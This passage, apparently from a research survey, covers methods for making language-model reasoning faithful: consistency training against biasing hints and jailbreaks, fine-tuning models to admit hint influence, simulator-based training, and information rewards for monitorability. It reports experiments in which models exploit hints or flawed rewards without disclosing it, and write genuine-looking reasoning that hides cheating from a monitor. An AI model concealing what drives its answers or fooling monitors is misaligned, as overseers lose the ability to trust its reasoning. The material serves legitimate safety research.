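| Hindsight | Good bets win in the examples, but not in the question | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Irrelevant fact | Trivia about the first letter of one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Option order | Two texts to compare, in either order | 51 | 48 | 49 |
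| Average of the eight held-out biases | | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT's headline reductions, 86% on the trained bias and 37% on the held-out ones, are relative to the untrained model. Relative to the control, which is the fairer test of the hinted prompts' effect, the reductions are about 81% and 29%.

Results vary a lot between biases. The trained model became much less likely to copy a wrong example, but it still usually followed a wrong argument. Chua and colleagues suggest that a wrong argument gives the model faulty steps to copy, whereas most of the other biases draw it towards a particular option. Varied wording also mattered, and when they trained with only one version of the suggested answer, the average reduction on held-out biases was 20%.

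In another experiment, they put hints only in training examples with an answer but no reasoning. This still reduced biased reasoning on the held-out biases by 30%. So most of the benefit doesn't require training on unbiased reasoning, which suggests that hints often influence the model's choice of answer, and the model then reasons toward that answer.

### Biased arguments that make sense

A reader can catch some biased reasoning without knowing the subject. In a question about what is most likely to produce stronger economic growth, the right answer is investment tax credits, but the prompt biases GPT-3.5 towards a falling stock of capital goods. In one response, the model writes that a falling stock is unlikely to produce growth, then chooses it anyway. In another, it argues that the stock may be falling because businesses are investing in more efficient technology. This argument is wrong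 but coherent, so a grader who can't check the economics might accept it, and training on that grader's approval would reward similar arguments.

Chua and colleagues rated such arguments by hand, without knowing which model had written them. They used exam questions from MMLU that they couldn't answer themselves.

| Share of all chains | Untrained (%) | Control (%) | BCT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent argument for the biased answer | 27.2 | 21.9 | 15.1 |
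| Incoherent argument for the biased answer | 24.1 | 24.7 | 20.8 |

BCT reduced the coherent kind more than the incoherent kind, though the control alone produced over two-fifths of the drop. These counts include wrong answers the model would have given without any bias, so even a perfectly trained model wouldn't reach zero.

Accuracy on prompts without a biasing hint fell only slightly, from 62.9% for the untrained model to 61.5% for the trained model, compared with 61.1% for the control. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 59.0%. But the model became more likely to ignore what users wanted. On tasks such as repeating a text word for word, including its mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, compared with 49.5% for the control.

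### More faithful or only less biased?

BCT removes a hint's influence rather than teaching the model to admit it. Chua and colleagues argue that this still makes the reasoning more faithful because it improves simulatability, which is how well a reader can predict the model's behaviour from its explanation. Someone who reads the model's claim that oil spills reduce nutrients would expect it to say so again when a user suggests (B), and this prediction is more likely to hold after training. In their view, faithfulness requires consistency but not correctness, and consistency may be much easier to check when nobody can verify the individual steps.

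This argument applies only to hints that no longer influence the answer, since the model then has no influence to disclose. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 reasoning chains that ended in a biased answer. When the hint was a suggested answer, GPT-3.5 mentioned it in 4% of these chains and the BCT model in none. When the hint was a wrong argument, GPT-3.5 mentioned it in 4% and the BCT model in 6%. Neither model mentioned any of the other seven biases. When the trained model does follow a hint, its reasoning is about as misleading as before training. Other methods keep the hint's influence but make it visible in the reasoning.

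BCT also doesn't require the answer to depend on the reasoning. By Zaman and Srivastava's measures, the hint would have direct and indirect effects of zero on a perfectly trained model, because it would change neither the reasoning nor the answer that follows. But a model that chose (A) before writing any reasoning could be just as consistent, because the training doesn't stop it from going straight from the question to the answer. Chua and colleagues would have needed to cut or corrupt the reasoning to find out whether the answers depended on it more after training, and they report no such test.

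The method also needs a clean version of the prompt. For most hints, deleting some text is enough, but a multiple-choice question always lists its options in some order. A developer could train the model to give the same answer when the options are reordered, but no order provides an unbiased answer to copy. Biases learned in earlier training pose a similar problem, because they can affect the clean reasoning too, and BCT would then reinforce them.

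### Matching outputs or internal states

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied BCT to newer models and compared it with a version that works on the network's internal states. To test whether those states matter, they first overwrote Gemma 2 2B's states with those from the clean prompt while it processed a hinted prompt. The model then resisted the hint 86% of the time, up from 49%.

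Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model to produce similar states by itself. Its loss is the average, over tokens t and layers l, of

‖ hₜₗ(P′) − sg(h⁰ₜₗ(P)) ‖²,

where h is a state of the model in training, h⁰ is the matching state of the original model, and sg is the stop-gradient operator described earlier. The average covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, after the hint. Training on all positions made the model behave erratically.

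The table shows how often each model resisted a wrong suggestion on MMLU, and its accuracy without one:

| Model | Resisted, untrained (%) | BCT (%) | ACT (%) | Accuracy, untrained (%) | BCT (%) | ACT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
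| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

The two methods did about equally well, although they changed the models differently. On Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the internal states for the two prompts further apart, while ACT barely raised the probability of the clean response. These experiments measure answers, and Gemini ran with its thinking turned off, so they add evidence about bias but not about whether the reasoning is faithful.

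When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on old responses from GPT-3.5 instead of its own, its accuracy fell to 66.4%, which supports using the model's own responses as targets.

Irpan and colleagues also treated jailbreaks as a consistency problem. A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in extra text, such as a role-play, so that a model answers it instead of refusing. BCT trains the model to refuse the wrapped request as it refused the plain one. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9% with BCT and to 52.2% with ACT. But on a set of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, the share Gemini answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1% with BCT and to 95.2% with ACT. Unlike Chua and colleagues, Irpan and colleagues had to discard any response to a plain request that wasn't a refusal, since the method could otherwise make a model consistently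 unsafe.

### When the hint is right

A model can satisfy any of these losses by ignoring the hint, including when the hint is correct. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, using BCT, ACT and two related methods. One of the related methods matches attention patterns, and the other uses reinforcement learning to make the model give the hinted answer equally often with and without the hint. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, which answered with a single letter and no reasoning.

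Correct hints lost at least as much influence as wrong ones. They lost 1.10 to 1.36 times as much for every method and model except BCT on Llama, which barely reduced the influence of wrong hints in this test. Gupta and colleagues then gave BCT access to the correct answers, so that its training targets agreed with correct hints. The model still didn't learn to tell correct hints from wrong ones, and training mostly just reduced the influence of both by less.

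Whether this is a fault depends on whether the hint is evidence about the answer. Trivia about the first letter of an option should never affect the answer, even if it happens to point to the right one. But the professor in Jia and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is right 75% of the time, so the professor's guess is useful evidence for a model that can't solve the problem. A faithful model could use the guess and say so, whereas BCT would train it to ignore the guess.

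The effect of the training also depended on where the hint appeared. Gupta and colleagues placed every training hint before the question. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, ACT removed less than a tenth of its influence, and BCT made Llama follow it more often than before training. Varying the hint's position in training, as Chua and colleagues had done, made BCT work for hints at the end too, but halved its effect on Llama for hints at the beginning.

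The control trained each model on its own clean answers. This gave Gemma two-thirds of BCT's reduction in following the trained hint, but it made Llama follow hints more. The share of the benefit that comes from the hinted prompts therefore varies by model, and a study can't measure it without this control.

Consistency training can backfire if the model already misbehaves. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven methods on 108 models that had been fine-tuned to misbehave. The training generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but it increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. Africa and Mani think the main cause of these changes may be the process that generates the training targets, which can shift the distribution of responses. This is a reason to check the clean responses before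 training a model to repeat them.

### From hints to a general consistency test

*Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses related questions rather than removing a hint from the prompt. As Chua and colleagues describe it, the model explains its answer to one question, then sees that explanation while it reasons about a changed question. Its consistent responses become the training data. After this training, the model in the earlier eagle example should either say that penguins can fly too or give a better reason in the first place.

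This comes closer to training for simulatability than BCT does, because the explanation itself determines what the model should say next. It also doesn't need an unbiased prompt. But if the first explanation is wrong, training for consistency could spread the mistake. For example, a model could conclude that penguins can fly because that is consistent with its explanation.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for such relationships in general, instead of scoring each response by itself. They define a consistency function for two prompts x₁ and x₂ and their responses y₁ and y₂:

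φ = 1[ R(x₁, x₂) → S(y₁, y₂) ] − 1.

R is a relationship between the prompts, and S is the relationship that should hold between the responses when R holds. The score is 0 if the responses satisfy this rule and −1 if they break it. For sycophancy, R holds if the prompts contain the same question but different user opinions, and S holds if the responses mean the same thing.

They propose a different rule for chain-of-thought faithfulness. A tester finds a factor that the chain describes as decisive, changes it in the prompt, and checks whether the model then behaves as the chain implies. Suppose the chain reads "The professor says (B), and that settles it", and the model switches to (D) when the professor's opinion is removed from the prompt. The model passes this test because its chain explains the change, but it fails the sycophancy rule because its answer changed.

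Under the faithfulness rule, the tester changes only factors that the chain mentions, so the test would miss a chain that argues for (B) without mentioning the professor. BCT is strongest in this case, but it covers only hints that the developer thought to include and hints that resemble them. A developer who wants both properties would have to test the factors that the reasoning mentions and those it leaves out.

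Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy a consistency rule by giving vague answers that never contradict one another, so they suggest combining φ with an ordinary training objective that rewards useful responses. They also consider the objection that their approach only moves the difficulty into choosing the right rule. They reply that judging whether two responses agree is often easier than writing a correct one. This is plausible for suggested answers, but less so for long arguments that differ in many small ways.

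They hope more broadly that training on some kinds of consistency will make models more consistent in general, much as instruction tuning teaches models to follow instructions they haven't seen before. The paper doesn't test this, and the existing evidence is mixed. BCT carried over to several biases that GPT-3.5 hadn't trained on. But when Chua and colleagues asked each question in ten different wordings, the model's answers varied slightly more after training, with average entropy rising from 1.01 to 1.10 bits. The control also scored 1.10, so learning to ignore a user's suggestion didn't make the model's answers more stable when only the wording changed.

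## Training the reasoning to reveal what drove the answer

A developer can train a model to disclose a hint's influence rather than try to remove it with consistency training. After such training, the model may still answer (B) because a professor said so, but its reasoning has to mention the professor, so a monitor can detect the influence.

Changes to the gradients and some of the other methods described earlier raised disclosure as a side effect, as did plain outcome rewards in some experiments. But an outcome reward can also barely change disclosure. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can learn to exploit hints systematically during reinforcement learning while seldom mentioning them. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues built on that set-up in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025).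 When they rewarded Llama 3.1 8B only for its final answers, the share of hint-driven answers whose reasoning disclosed the hint rose from 8% to 11%.

### Editing an admission into the reasoning

Their own method, verbalization fine-tuning (VFT), comes before the reinforcement learning. They ask the model each question with and without a hint that points to a wrong option. The training response to the hinted prompt then depends on what the model did:

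| What the model did | Training response |
|---|---|
| Switched to the hinted option without mentioning the hint | Reasoning from the clean prompt, edited to admit that the hint decides the answer |
| Switched and disclosed the hint | Its own response, unchanged |
| Kept its answer | Reasoning from the clean prompt |

Llama almost never disclosed a hint unprompted, so nearly all the admissions came from the editor, Claude 4 Sonnet. The editor changes as little as it can. It starts from the clean reasoning because a hint often distorts the reasoning that the model writes when the hint is present. In one question, a state bars its agencies from buying from companies that do business with Cuba. The clean reasoning leads to option (C), that the law interferes with foreign policy, but the prompt makes it look as if the model has already answered (B). The editor adds an early mention that the first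 response suggested (B), refers to it again where the options are weighed, and changes the ending to choose (B) because of it.

Turpin and colleagues fine-tuned on two kinds of hint. Then they ran GRPO with a deliberately flawed reward. On hinted prompts, which made up 90% of the data, the model earned the reward for the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. On clean prompts it earned the reward for the correct answer. This stage used seven kinds of hint, five of them new to the model. The main measure is the share of all responses that follow a hint without disclosing it:

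(1 − disclosure rate) × influence rate.

For the five new hints, the results were:

| Training before the flawed reward | Disclosed, before (%) | Disclosed, after (%) | Undisclosed share of all responses, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 11 | 9 | 88 |
| BCT | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 99 |
| VFT | 43 | 94 | 6 | 6 |

BCT did best before training with the flawed reward began. It had taught the model to resist hints, but the flawed reward reinforced following them. After that training, all three models followed hints at least 99% of the time, and the BCT model almost never mentioned them.

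Disclosure rose from 43% to 94% even though the reward didn't depend on it. Before the reinforcement learning, the VFT model wrongly claimed that a hint had influenced its answer in about 3% of the cases where the hint had no influence. A rough calculation from this rate and the figures in the table suggests that the hint had determined about 60% of the answers that came with an admission and about 6% of those that didn't. An attempt with an admission was therefore much more likely to earn the reward, and GRPO reinforces every token of a rewarded attempt, including the admission. The model without VFT had few admissions to reinforce.

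The five new hints were absent from the fine-tuning but appeared in the reinforcement learning. In a stricter experiment, Turpin and colleagues left three of them out of both. The model learned to follow those three hints anyway, and the undisclosed share was 15% with VFT, 63% with no earlier training and 66% with BCT.

VFT lowered accuracy on clean MMLU questions from 73% to 70%. After training on the flawed reward, accuracy was about 63%, close to the 65% of a model trained on the same reward without VFT, so the reward lowered accuracy more than VFT did. The reward also made the admissions less useful. Before that training, many admissions gave both the hinted answer and the one that the reasoning favoured. Afterwards, most were closer to "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C", which alerts a monitor but doesn't reveal what the model would otherwise have answered. Turpin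 and colleagues also warn that a model trained to discuss exploits in its reasoning might discover complicated ones that it would otherwise never have tried.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the model's other answers

Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST), the method of Hase and Potts, replaces the question "does the reasoning mention the hint?" with a prediction. Each training item is a pair of questions, P and P\*. In the first version, P contains a hint and P\* is the same question without it. The model writes a chain C and an answer A for P, and separately gives an answer A\* to P\*. A second model, the simulator g, then predicts A\*, once with the chain and once without:

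F = 1[ g(P, C, A, P\*) = A\* ]

F₀ = 1[ g(P, A, P\*) = A\* ]

F₀ is the baseline, measured when the simulator is given only the answer. The chain helped the simulator if F is 1 and F₀ is 0, and misled it if F is 0 and F₀ is 1.

One of their questions asks how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun had twice its mass. The options are (A) four times as much and (B) twice as much, and a comment beside (A) marks it as correct and adds that the language model shouldn't see this. gpt-oss-120b answers (A) with the comment and (B) without it. Before training, the model's chain of thought just asserted that (A) was correct. After training, the model worked out that the force doubles, wrote that the comment "seems wrong physically", and chose (A) because the comment marked it as correct. A simulator can tell from this reasoning that the model would answer (B) without the comment, but the answer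 the user gets is still wrong.

When a chain fails the test, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. For hints, the instructions to the rewriter fix the shape of the result. If the hint changed the answer, the new chain must argue strongly for the clean answer, state that it will change the answer because of the hint, and then give the hinted answer. If the hint made no difference, the chain must state that too. The rewritten chain becomes a positive example (C⁺) and the failed one a negative example (C⁻), and the loss is

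−R log p(C⁺, A⁺ | P) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(C⁻, A⁻ | P) + ε),

where ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. As printed, the second term should do very little, because the probability of any particular chain of a hundred words is practically zero. It would matter if the software applied it token by token. Hase and Potts saw little difference when they replaced 0.4 with 0.1 or 1.

The weight R is 5 for chains that helped or misled the simulator. The baseline rarely predicts that a hint changed an answer, so most of the chains that help come from cases where a hint did change the answer. Training on them also teaches the model to give the hinted answer, and a weight above 5 can make it follow hints more often. To keep the clean answers stable, Hase and Potts add 80% of the clean questions to the training data, paired with the model's own responses, at a weight of 1. They then sample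 new responses and repeat the process for up to six rounds.

In the second version, a language model writes P\* as a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least" or by asking about a mixture of gases instead of salt water. They keep only questions on which the simulator and the model disagree about which answer is correct, so the simulator can't succeed by giving its own answer. Rewriting fails more often here, so they also sample 16 chains for each question in the hope that one passes.

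### What the simulator could predict after training

Hints usually leave the answer unchanged, so plain accuracy is a poor score for a monitor. Hase and Potts use the G-mean,

G = √( recall × (1 − false-positive rate) ),

where recall is the share of hint-driven answers that the monitor catches and the false-positive rate is the share of other answers that it flags by mistake. Take an invented case of 1,000 answers, 150 of which changed because of a hint. A monitor catches 90 of the 150 and wrongly flags 34 of the other 850. Its recall is 0.60, its false-positive rate is 0.04, and G = √(0.60 × 0.96) ≈ 0.76. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right 85% of the time and have a G-mean of zero.

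With hints, CST raised the G-mean of gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points on four datasets covering logical entailment (SNLI), two kinds of ethical judgement, and law. The answer-only baseline barely changed, so the gain came from the reasoning. On SNLI, recall rose from 12% to 87% with a false-positive rate below 3%. These figures imply a G-mean gain of more than 48 points, so they may describe a different set of runs.

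Asking for faithful reasoning in the prompt worked less well than CST. The best prompt, which described the simulation test to Qwen3-235B, raised its G-mean by 11 points, while CST raised it by 36. Larger Qwen3 models were no easier to monitor at first but gained more from CST. On hints outside the training set, the 4-billion and 235-billion-parameter versions both started at 35% and finished at 61% and 70%, respectively.

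Rewriting also beat pure reinforcement learning on the same objective. The G-mean on MMLU reached 78% in two hours with rewriting, but took more than ten hours to reach that level using reinforcement learning with eight sampled chains per question. The gap was larger on six held-out kinds of hint, where rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning levelled off at about 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average chain from 137 to 187 words, while the average with rewriting was 133.

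Disclosure carried over to other datasets too. After training on MMLU with hints, the smaller gpt-oss-20b had these G-means:

| Questions | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (used in training) | 51.0 | 79.1 |
| ARC (science) | 54.7 | 89.8 |
| Everyday ethics | 35.8 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 24.7 | 71.8 |

Accuracy usually fell by one or two points, but in one test on held-out science and engineering questions it fell only from 90.2% to 90.1%.

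The gains on general questions were much smaller. The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points, and only part of that came from the reasoning. On SNLI, the chain's improvement over the answer-only baseline rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points, and on one ethics set it rose from 1.5 to 3.0. On the other ethics set and on law, the baseline itself improved, so the model's answers had become easier to predict without the chain. Accuracy did not improve on MMLU.

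Hase and Potts trained separately on hints and on general questions and saw no transfer between the two. A side experiment suggests a reason for the weak general results. They moved the hint from P to P\*, so the model had to describe in advance how a hint would affect it. The trained model guessed which hint was coming, and when it guessed wrong, its chain of thought didn't help the simulator. Similarly, a generated question can change almost any feature of the original, and the model can't tell which one to explain.

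Hints against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect or a professor rejecting it, were also difficult. For Qwen3-235B, CST raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% on ordinary hints but only from 53% to 57% on hints against an option. This test used the same four hints against an option as the training, with new questions. The model had fitted its training examples perfectly, so it seems to have memorised them. Hase and Potts note that language models have had trouble with negation, but a model with a general ability to notice what changed its answer should have managed both kinds of hint. Every question has two options, so a hint that rules out (A) carries the same information as one that recommends (B).

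Hase and Potts also trained gpt-oss-120b with their own version of VFT, which raised the G-mean by 5 points, compared with 27 for CST. This doesn't settle which method a developer should use, because Turpin and colleagues designed VFT to precede training with a reward that encourages hint-following, and its largest gain in disclosure came during that later stage. Nobody has shown whether disclosure learned through CST would persist through such training.

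### When a reward model punishes admissions

Later training can also make a model less likely to disclose what drove its answer. Preference training often uses a reward model, which scores the text of a response without access to the process that produced it. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, built two tasks in which this matters. In one, the model has to solve an algebra problem whose solution appears in the prompt among other solved problems, with an instruction not to use the solutions. In the other, the model has to choose a male or female pronoun for someone, given the person's profession and an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

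On the algebra task, the reward model gave correct answers a lower score when the reasoning disclosed use of the solution. The model can therefore score higher by using the solution without disclosing it. When Ferreira and colleagues sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B and kept the highest-scoring one, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% and the disclosure rate fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

To fix this, they give the reward model information about what caused the answer. They ask the same question again with the solution swapped for an unrelated one, or with the profession replaced by a neutral word such as "person". If the answer changes, they add an admission to the end of the original response before the reward model scores it. Under a stricter rule, they add the admission only if the answer was correct (or stereotyped) with the information but not without it. They then rank ten responses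 to each question and use the best and worst as a pair for DPO.

The table shows how often Llama, with the larger of two reward models, gave an answer that depended on the forbidden information without admitting it. "Majority" means the most common of 16 sampled answers.

| Training | Algebra, one answer (%) | Algebra, majority (%) | Pronouns, one answer (%) | Pronouns, majority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
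| None | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| DPO, ordinary scores | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| DPO, admission added if the answer changes | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| DPO, stricter rule | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

Across both reward models, the added admissions lowered this rate in 14 of 16 comparisons with ordinary DPO. On pronouns, they lowered it below the untrained model's rate. On algebra, the effect was small, and every trained model did worse than the untrained one by majority vote.

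The method removes the advantage of not admitting to using forbidden information, but does little to reward admitting it. It adds the same sentence whether or not the reasoning already contains an admission, so responses with and without one should get similar scores. It mostly pushes the model to stop using the information. On algebra, the reward model also gives correct answers higher scores, and the solution supplies those answers, which may be why the push was too weak there. The method also needs a clean version of each prompt, as consistency training does.

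### Rewarding information about the answer

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, dispense with the altered prompts. They reward I(A; C | P), the information that the chain adds about the answer once the prompt is known. GRPO already samples 16 attempts at each prompt, so they compare the answer's probability after its own chain with its average probability after all 16:

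Î = log p(A | P, C) − log [ (1/16) Σₖ p(A | P, Cₖ) ].

Suppose the model gives an answer a probability of 0.9 after its own chain. If the probability is also 0.9 after each of the other fifteen chains, Î is zero and the chain provides no information about this answer in particular. If the probability is 0.1 after each of the other fifteen, the average over all sixteen is 0.15 and Î is log 6, or about 1.8. The reward is Î divided by the length of the answer, multiplied by a constant and then capped.

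This doesn't guarantee that a monitor learns what it needs. Let Y be the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Y depends only on the prompt and the answer, and so

I(A; C | P) = I(Y; C | P) + I(A; C | Y, P).

Only the first term helps the monitor. A chain could raise the second by announcing the program's variable names while leaving out the cheating.

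Anwar and colleagues tried the reward in three settings that allow cheating. A coding task has two visible tests and a hidden one. A maths task accepts any negative number as well as the correct answer. A third task, translating theorems into the formal language Lean, accepts any statement that compiles, even a trivial one. A monitor reads the prompt and the chain of thought, and the model earns more if the monitor detects no cheating, so a model that cheats can increase its reward by hiding it.

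Without the information reward, the models learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give a cheating answer, and the monitor became less accurate. On maths and Lean, this happened even when the monitor played no part in the reward. With the information reward, the monitor stayed accurate on coding and maths, but less consistently on Lean. Cheating stopped on coding, never became established on maths, and became less common on Lean. On coding and maths, the monitor's final accuracy was close to its accuracy on a model trained directly on whether the monitor was right, a method that requires the true labels.

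A language model also judged how completely each final model's reasoning set out the steps to its answer, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Reward | Coding | Maths | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The maths column shows that this kind of score can be misleading. The second model's chains fooled the monitor, but the judge rated them almost as complete as the third model's.

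A model can most easily make its answer predictable from a chain by stating the answer there. Anwar and colleagues tested whether a model would do this by training gpt-oss-120b on graduate-level science questions. With an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of chains repeated the answer at least twice. The share rose to 55.1% when the prompt revealed that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. When the prompt described the reward formula and how to exploit it, the share was 26.0%, compared with 2.0% for a model given the same prompt but trained with only the task reward. Anwar and colleagues conclude that models seldom game the reward, because another model found explicit attempts in only about 1% of chains. But the repeated answers suggest that a model can drift towards exploiting the reward without stating that intention. Repeating the answer may not have increased the reward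 much, because an answer that is equally predictable from the other chains gets none, and the average information estimate rose only from 0.051 to 0.064.

### An accurate report or a learned phrase

VFT and CST both train on admissions that follow a pattern, so a model might learn the phrase without learning what affects its answers. If it used the phrase whenever a prompt contained a hint, its false-positive rate would be close to 100%. The rate was about 3% on new hints after VFT and below 3% on SNLI after CST. Both models therefore learned to distinguish hints that changed their answers from hints that didn't, at least for the kinds of hint tested.

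VFT's flawed reward removed much of that distinction. Turpin and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the disclosure rate and the share of unaffected answers without a false admission. It rose from 68% to 77% early in the reinforcement learning and then fell to 57%, where 50% is chance. If the disclosure rate was near its final 94% by then, the model was saying a hint had influenced it in about 80% of the cases where the hint hadn't. Turpin and colleagues point out that a model that always admits influence is almost always right in their environment, because the hint ends up deciding almost every answer. They expect this problem to be smaller when hints matter only some of the time in the training data, but they didn't test that.

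Even a small false-positive rate can be a problem if hidden influences are rare. Suppose hints change 2% of answers, and a monitor has the 87% recall and 3% false-positive rate reported for SNLI. In 1,000 answers, it would correctly flag about 17 and wrongly flag about 29.

Accurate admissions may also have a simpler explanation than self-knowledge. The rewritten chains in CST teach the model to work out the answer, compare it with the hint, and announce which one it will follow. If the model decides this way after training, its admissions are true because training has moved the decision into the text. That would help a monitor, but it wouldn't mean that the model can report on decisions it makes outside the text. An experimenter could test whether the decision happens in the text by changing "I will defer to his judgment" to "I will keep my own answer" and seeing whether the answer changes.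 Neither study reports such a test.

The results on new hints fit this explanation. A model can apply the routine to any hint that names an answer, whether it comes from a professor, a homeschooling mother or a ouija board, and all of CST's held-out hints named an answer. The routine is harder to apply when the hint only rules something out, and it doesn't help with general questions that contain no hint.

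On prompts without a planted hint, the VFT model sometimes wrote that it was biased towards one of the first options because it had considered them before the rest of the information. Turpin and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had invented this or noticed a real effect of the order. Asking the same questions with the options rearranged would help show which.

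## Whether faithfulness gains carry over to other metrics

Each method described so far raised a score on some test, but developers also need to know whether scores would rise on questions, hints and tests not used in training. A model that has learned to report hints, for example, may be no better at reporting anything else.

### Four kinds of transfer

A gain in faithfulness can carry over to:

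- new questions from the same collection as the training questions
- new datasets, with other subjects or formats
- new hints or edits, such as a ouija board where training used a professor, scored by the same rule
- a different metric, which scores another property of the reasoning

Carrying over to other metrics is the hardest test of a faithfulness gain because nobody has a record of how a large model really reached its answer. Each metric measures faithfulness only indirectly, and training can raise each score in a different way without making the model more faithful. A model can raise its early-answering score by delaying its conclusion, its adding-mistakes score by no longer checking its work, and its disclosure rate by mentioning every hint it sees. None of these habits alone would raise all three scores, so a gain on all three is stronger evidence of faithfulness.

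Two metrics can share a weakness. For example, early answering and filler tokens both give a good score to a model that merely copies the last line of its chain of thought.

Testing on held-out questions is routine, so the table below covers the other three kinds of transfer for the main methods described earlier. A dash means no result of that kind appears above, though someone may have run the test.

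| Method | Trained on | New datasets | New hints or edits | Metrics that training didn't target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian bottleneck | Predicting the answer from the chain alone | – | – | Damaged chains cost more accuracy |
| ReMUL | Agreement between other models and the writer | Small gains on four other benchmarks | – | Hint disclosure up 2.5 points, early answering up 0.03 |
| CoT Gradient | Correct answers, with updates only at reasoning tokens | – | After training without hints, about 90% of misled chains contained the hint | The prompt's share of the gradients fell |
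| CASE | Altered rationales and hints, plus a mask | Overall score 0.65, against 0.37 untuned, mostly from the mask | – | Answers changed more when dots replaced the reasoning |
| SCOTT | Rationales for wrong answers | – | – | Damaged rationales cost more accuracy |
| FRODO | Counterfactual chains | Accuracy only, 2 to 3 points higher | – | – |
| CIR and SR rewards | Effect of cutting the chain; a verifier's answers | Accuracy only, flat with CIR and 5 points up with SR | – | Each tended to raise the other, but models acknowledged hints less |
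| CRoS | Effect of scrambling the chain | Accuracy only, 1.3 points above the outcome reward | – | Acknowledgement of hints rose from 20% to 34% |
| BCT | Clean reasoning for hinted prompts | Biased reasoning fell from 23% to 3% | 43% to 27% on eight new biases (control: 38%) | No more consistent across rewordings |
| VFT | Edited admissions | – | Silent use of three new hints was 15%, against 63% without VFT | – |
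| CST | Reasoning that predicts the model's other answers | Monitor's G-mean up 28 to 47 points | 81% on six new kinds of hint, but no transfer to general questions | – |

Three of the seven results for new datasets concern only accuracy, which can rise without any change in faithfulness. The last column has no entry for FRODO, VFT or CST. Each entry it does have usually comes from one or two extra tests, and for the bottleneck and *CASE*, part of the gain comes from hiding the question. Comparing the entries is also risky because the models, questions and training all differ.

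### An early attempt with one metric

Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried three ways to raise faithfulness and measured all of them by early answering. For two of these, they had a model answer training questions and selected its highest-scoring chains of thought. They put these chains in the prompt as examples in one approach and fine-tuned the model on them in the other.

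The third approach, activation editing, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It trains a linear probe on each attention head to predict whether a chain will score above the median, then shifts the activations of the two, four or eight most predictive heads along their probes' directions while the model is writing.

The early-answering scores for fine-tuned GPT-3.5 were as follows, with margins of error of 0.02 or 0.03:

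| Fine-tuned on | AQuA (algebra) | LogiQA (logic) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| All of its own chains, one per question | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Only the highest-scoring of these | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| The best of ten chains per question | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Accuracy moved by no more than four points in any of these runs. Faithfulness rose most on LogiQA, where training GPT-3.5 on its own chains without any selection raised the score by 0.09, and choosing the best chains added another 0.02. On TruthfulQA, picking the best of ten chains did seem to help.

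Fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B's score on TruthfulQA but reduced its accuracy by about 20%. Adding examples to the prompt raised the score in most cases but often reduced accuracy. Activation editing did not improve results significantly, and the attention heads and editing strengths that worked best differed between datasets.

Ley and colleagues conclude that the gains did not generalise across datasets, meaning that the same recipe worked on one dataset but not on another. They used only one metric, early answering, so the LogiQA gain could be specific to it.

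### Training on one metric and testing on the others

Sun and colleagues addressed this with FaithMATE, a framework that trains the same model on one metric at a time and scores the result on all of them. It has four steps:

1. Sample 40 chains from the model for each training question.
2. Score every chain with the chosen metric.
3. Take the highest-scoring chain as the preferred output and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected output. Train with DPO on the pairs, or with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred chains alone.
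4. Have the trained model answer the test questions, and score its chains on all six metrics.

Four of the metrics are Lanham and colleagues' tests in graded form. With C̃ for the altered chain, the score is

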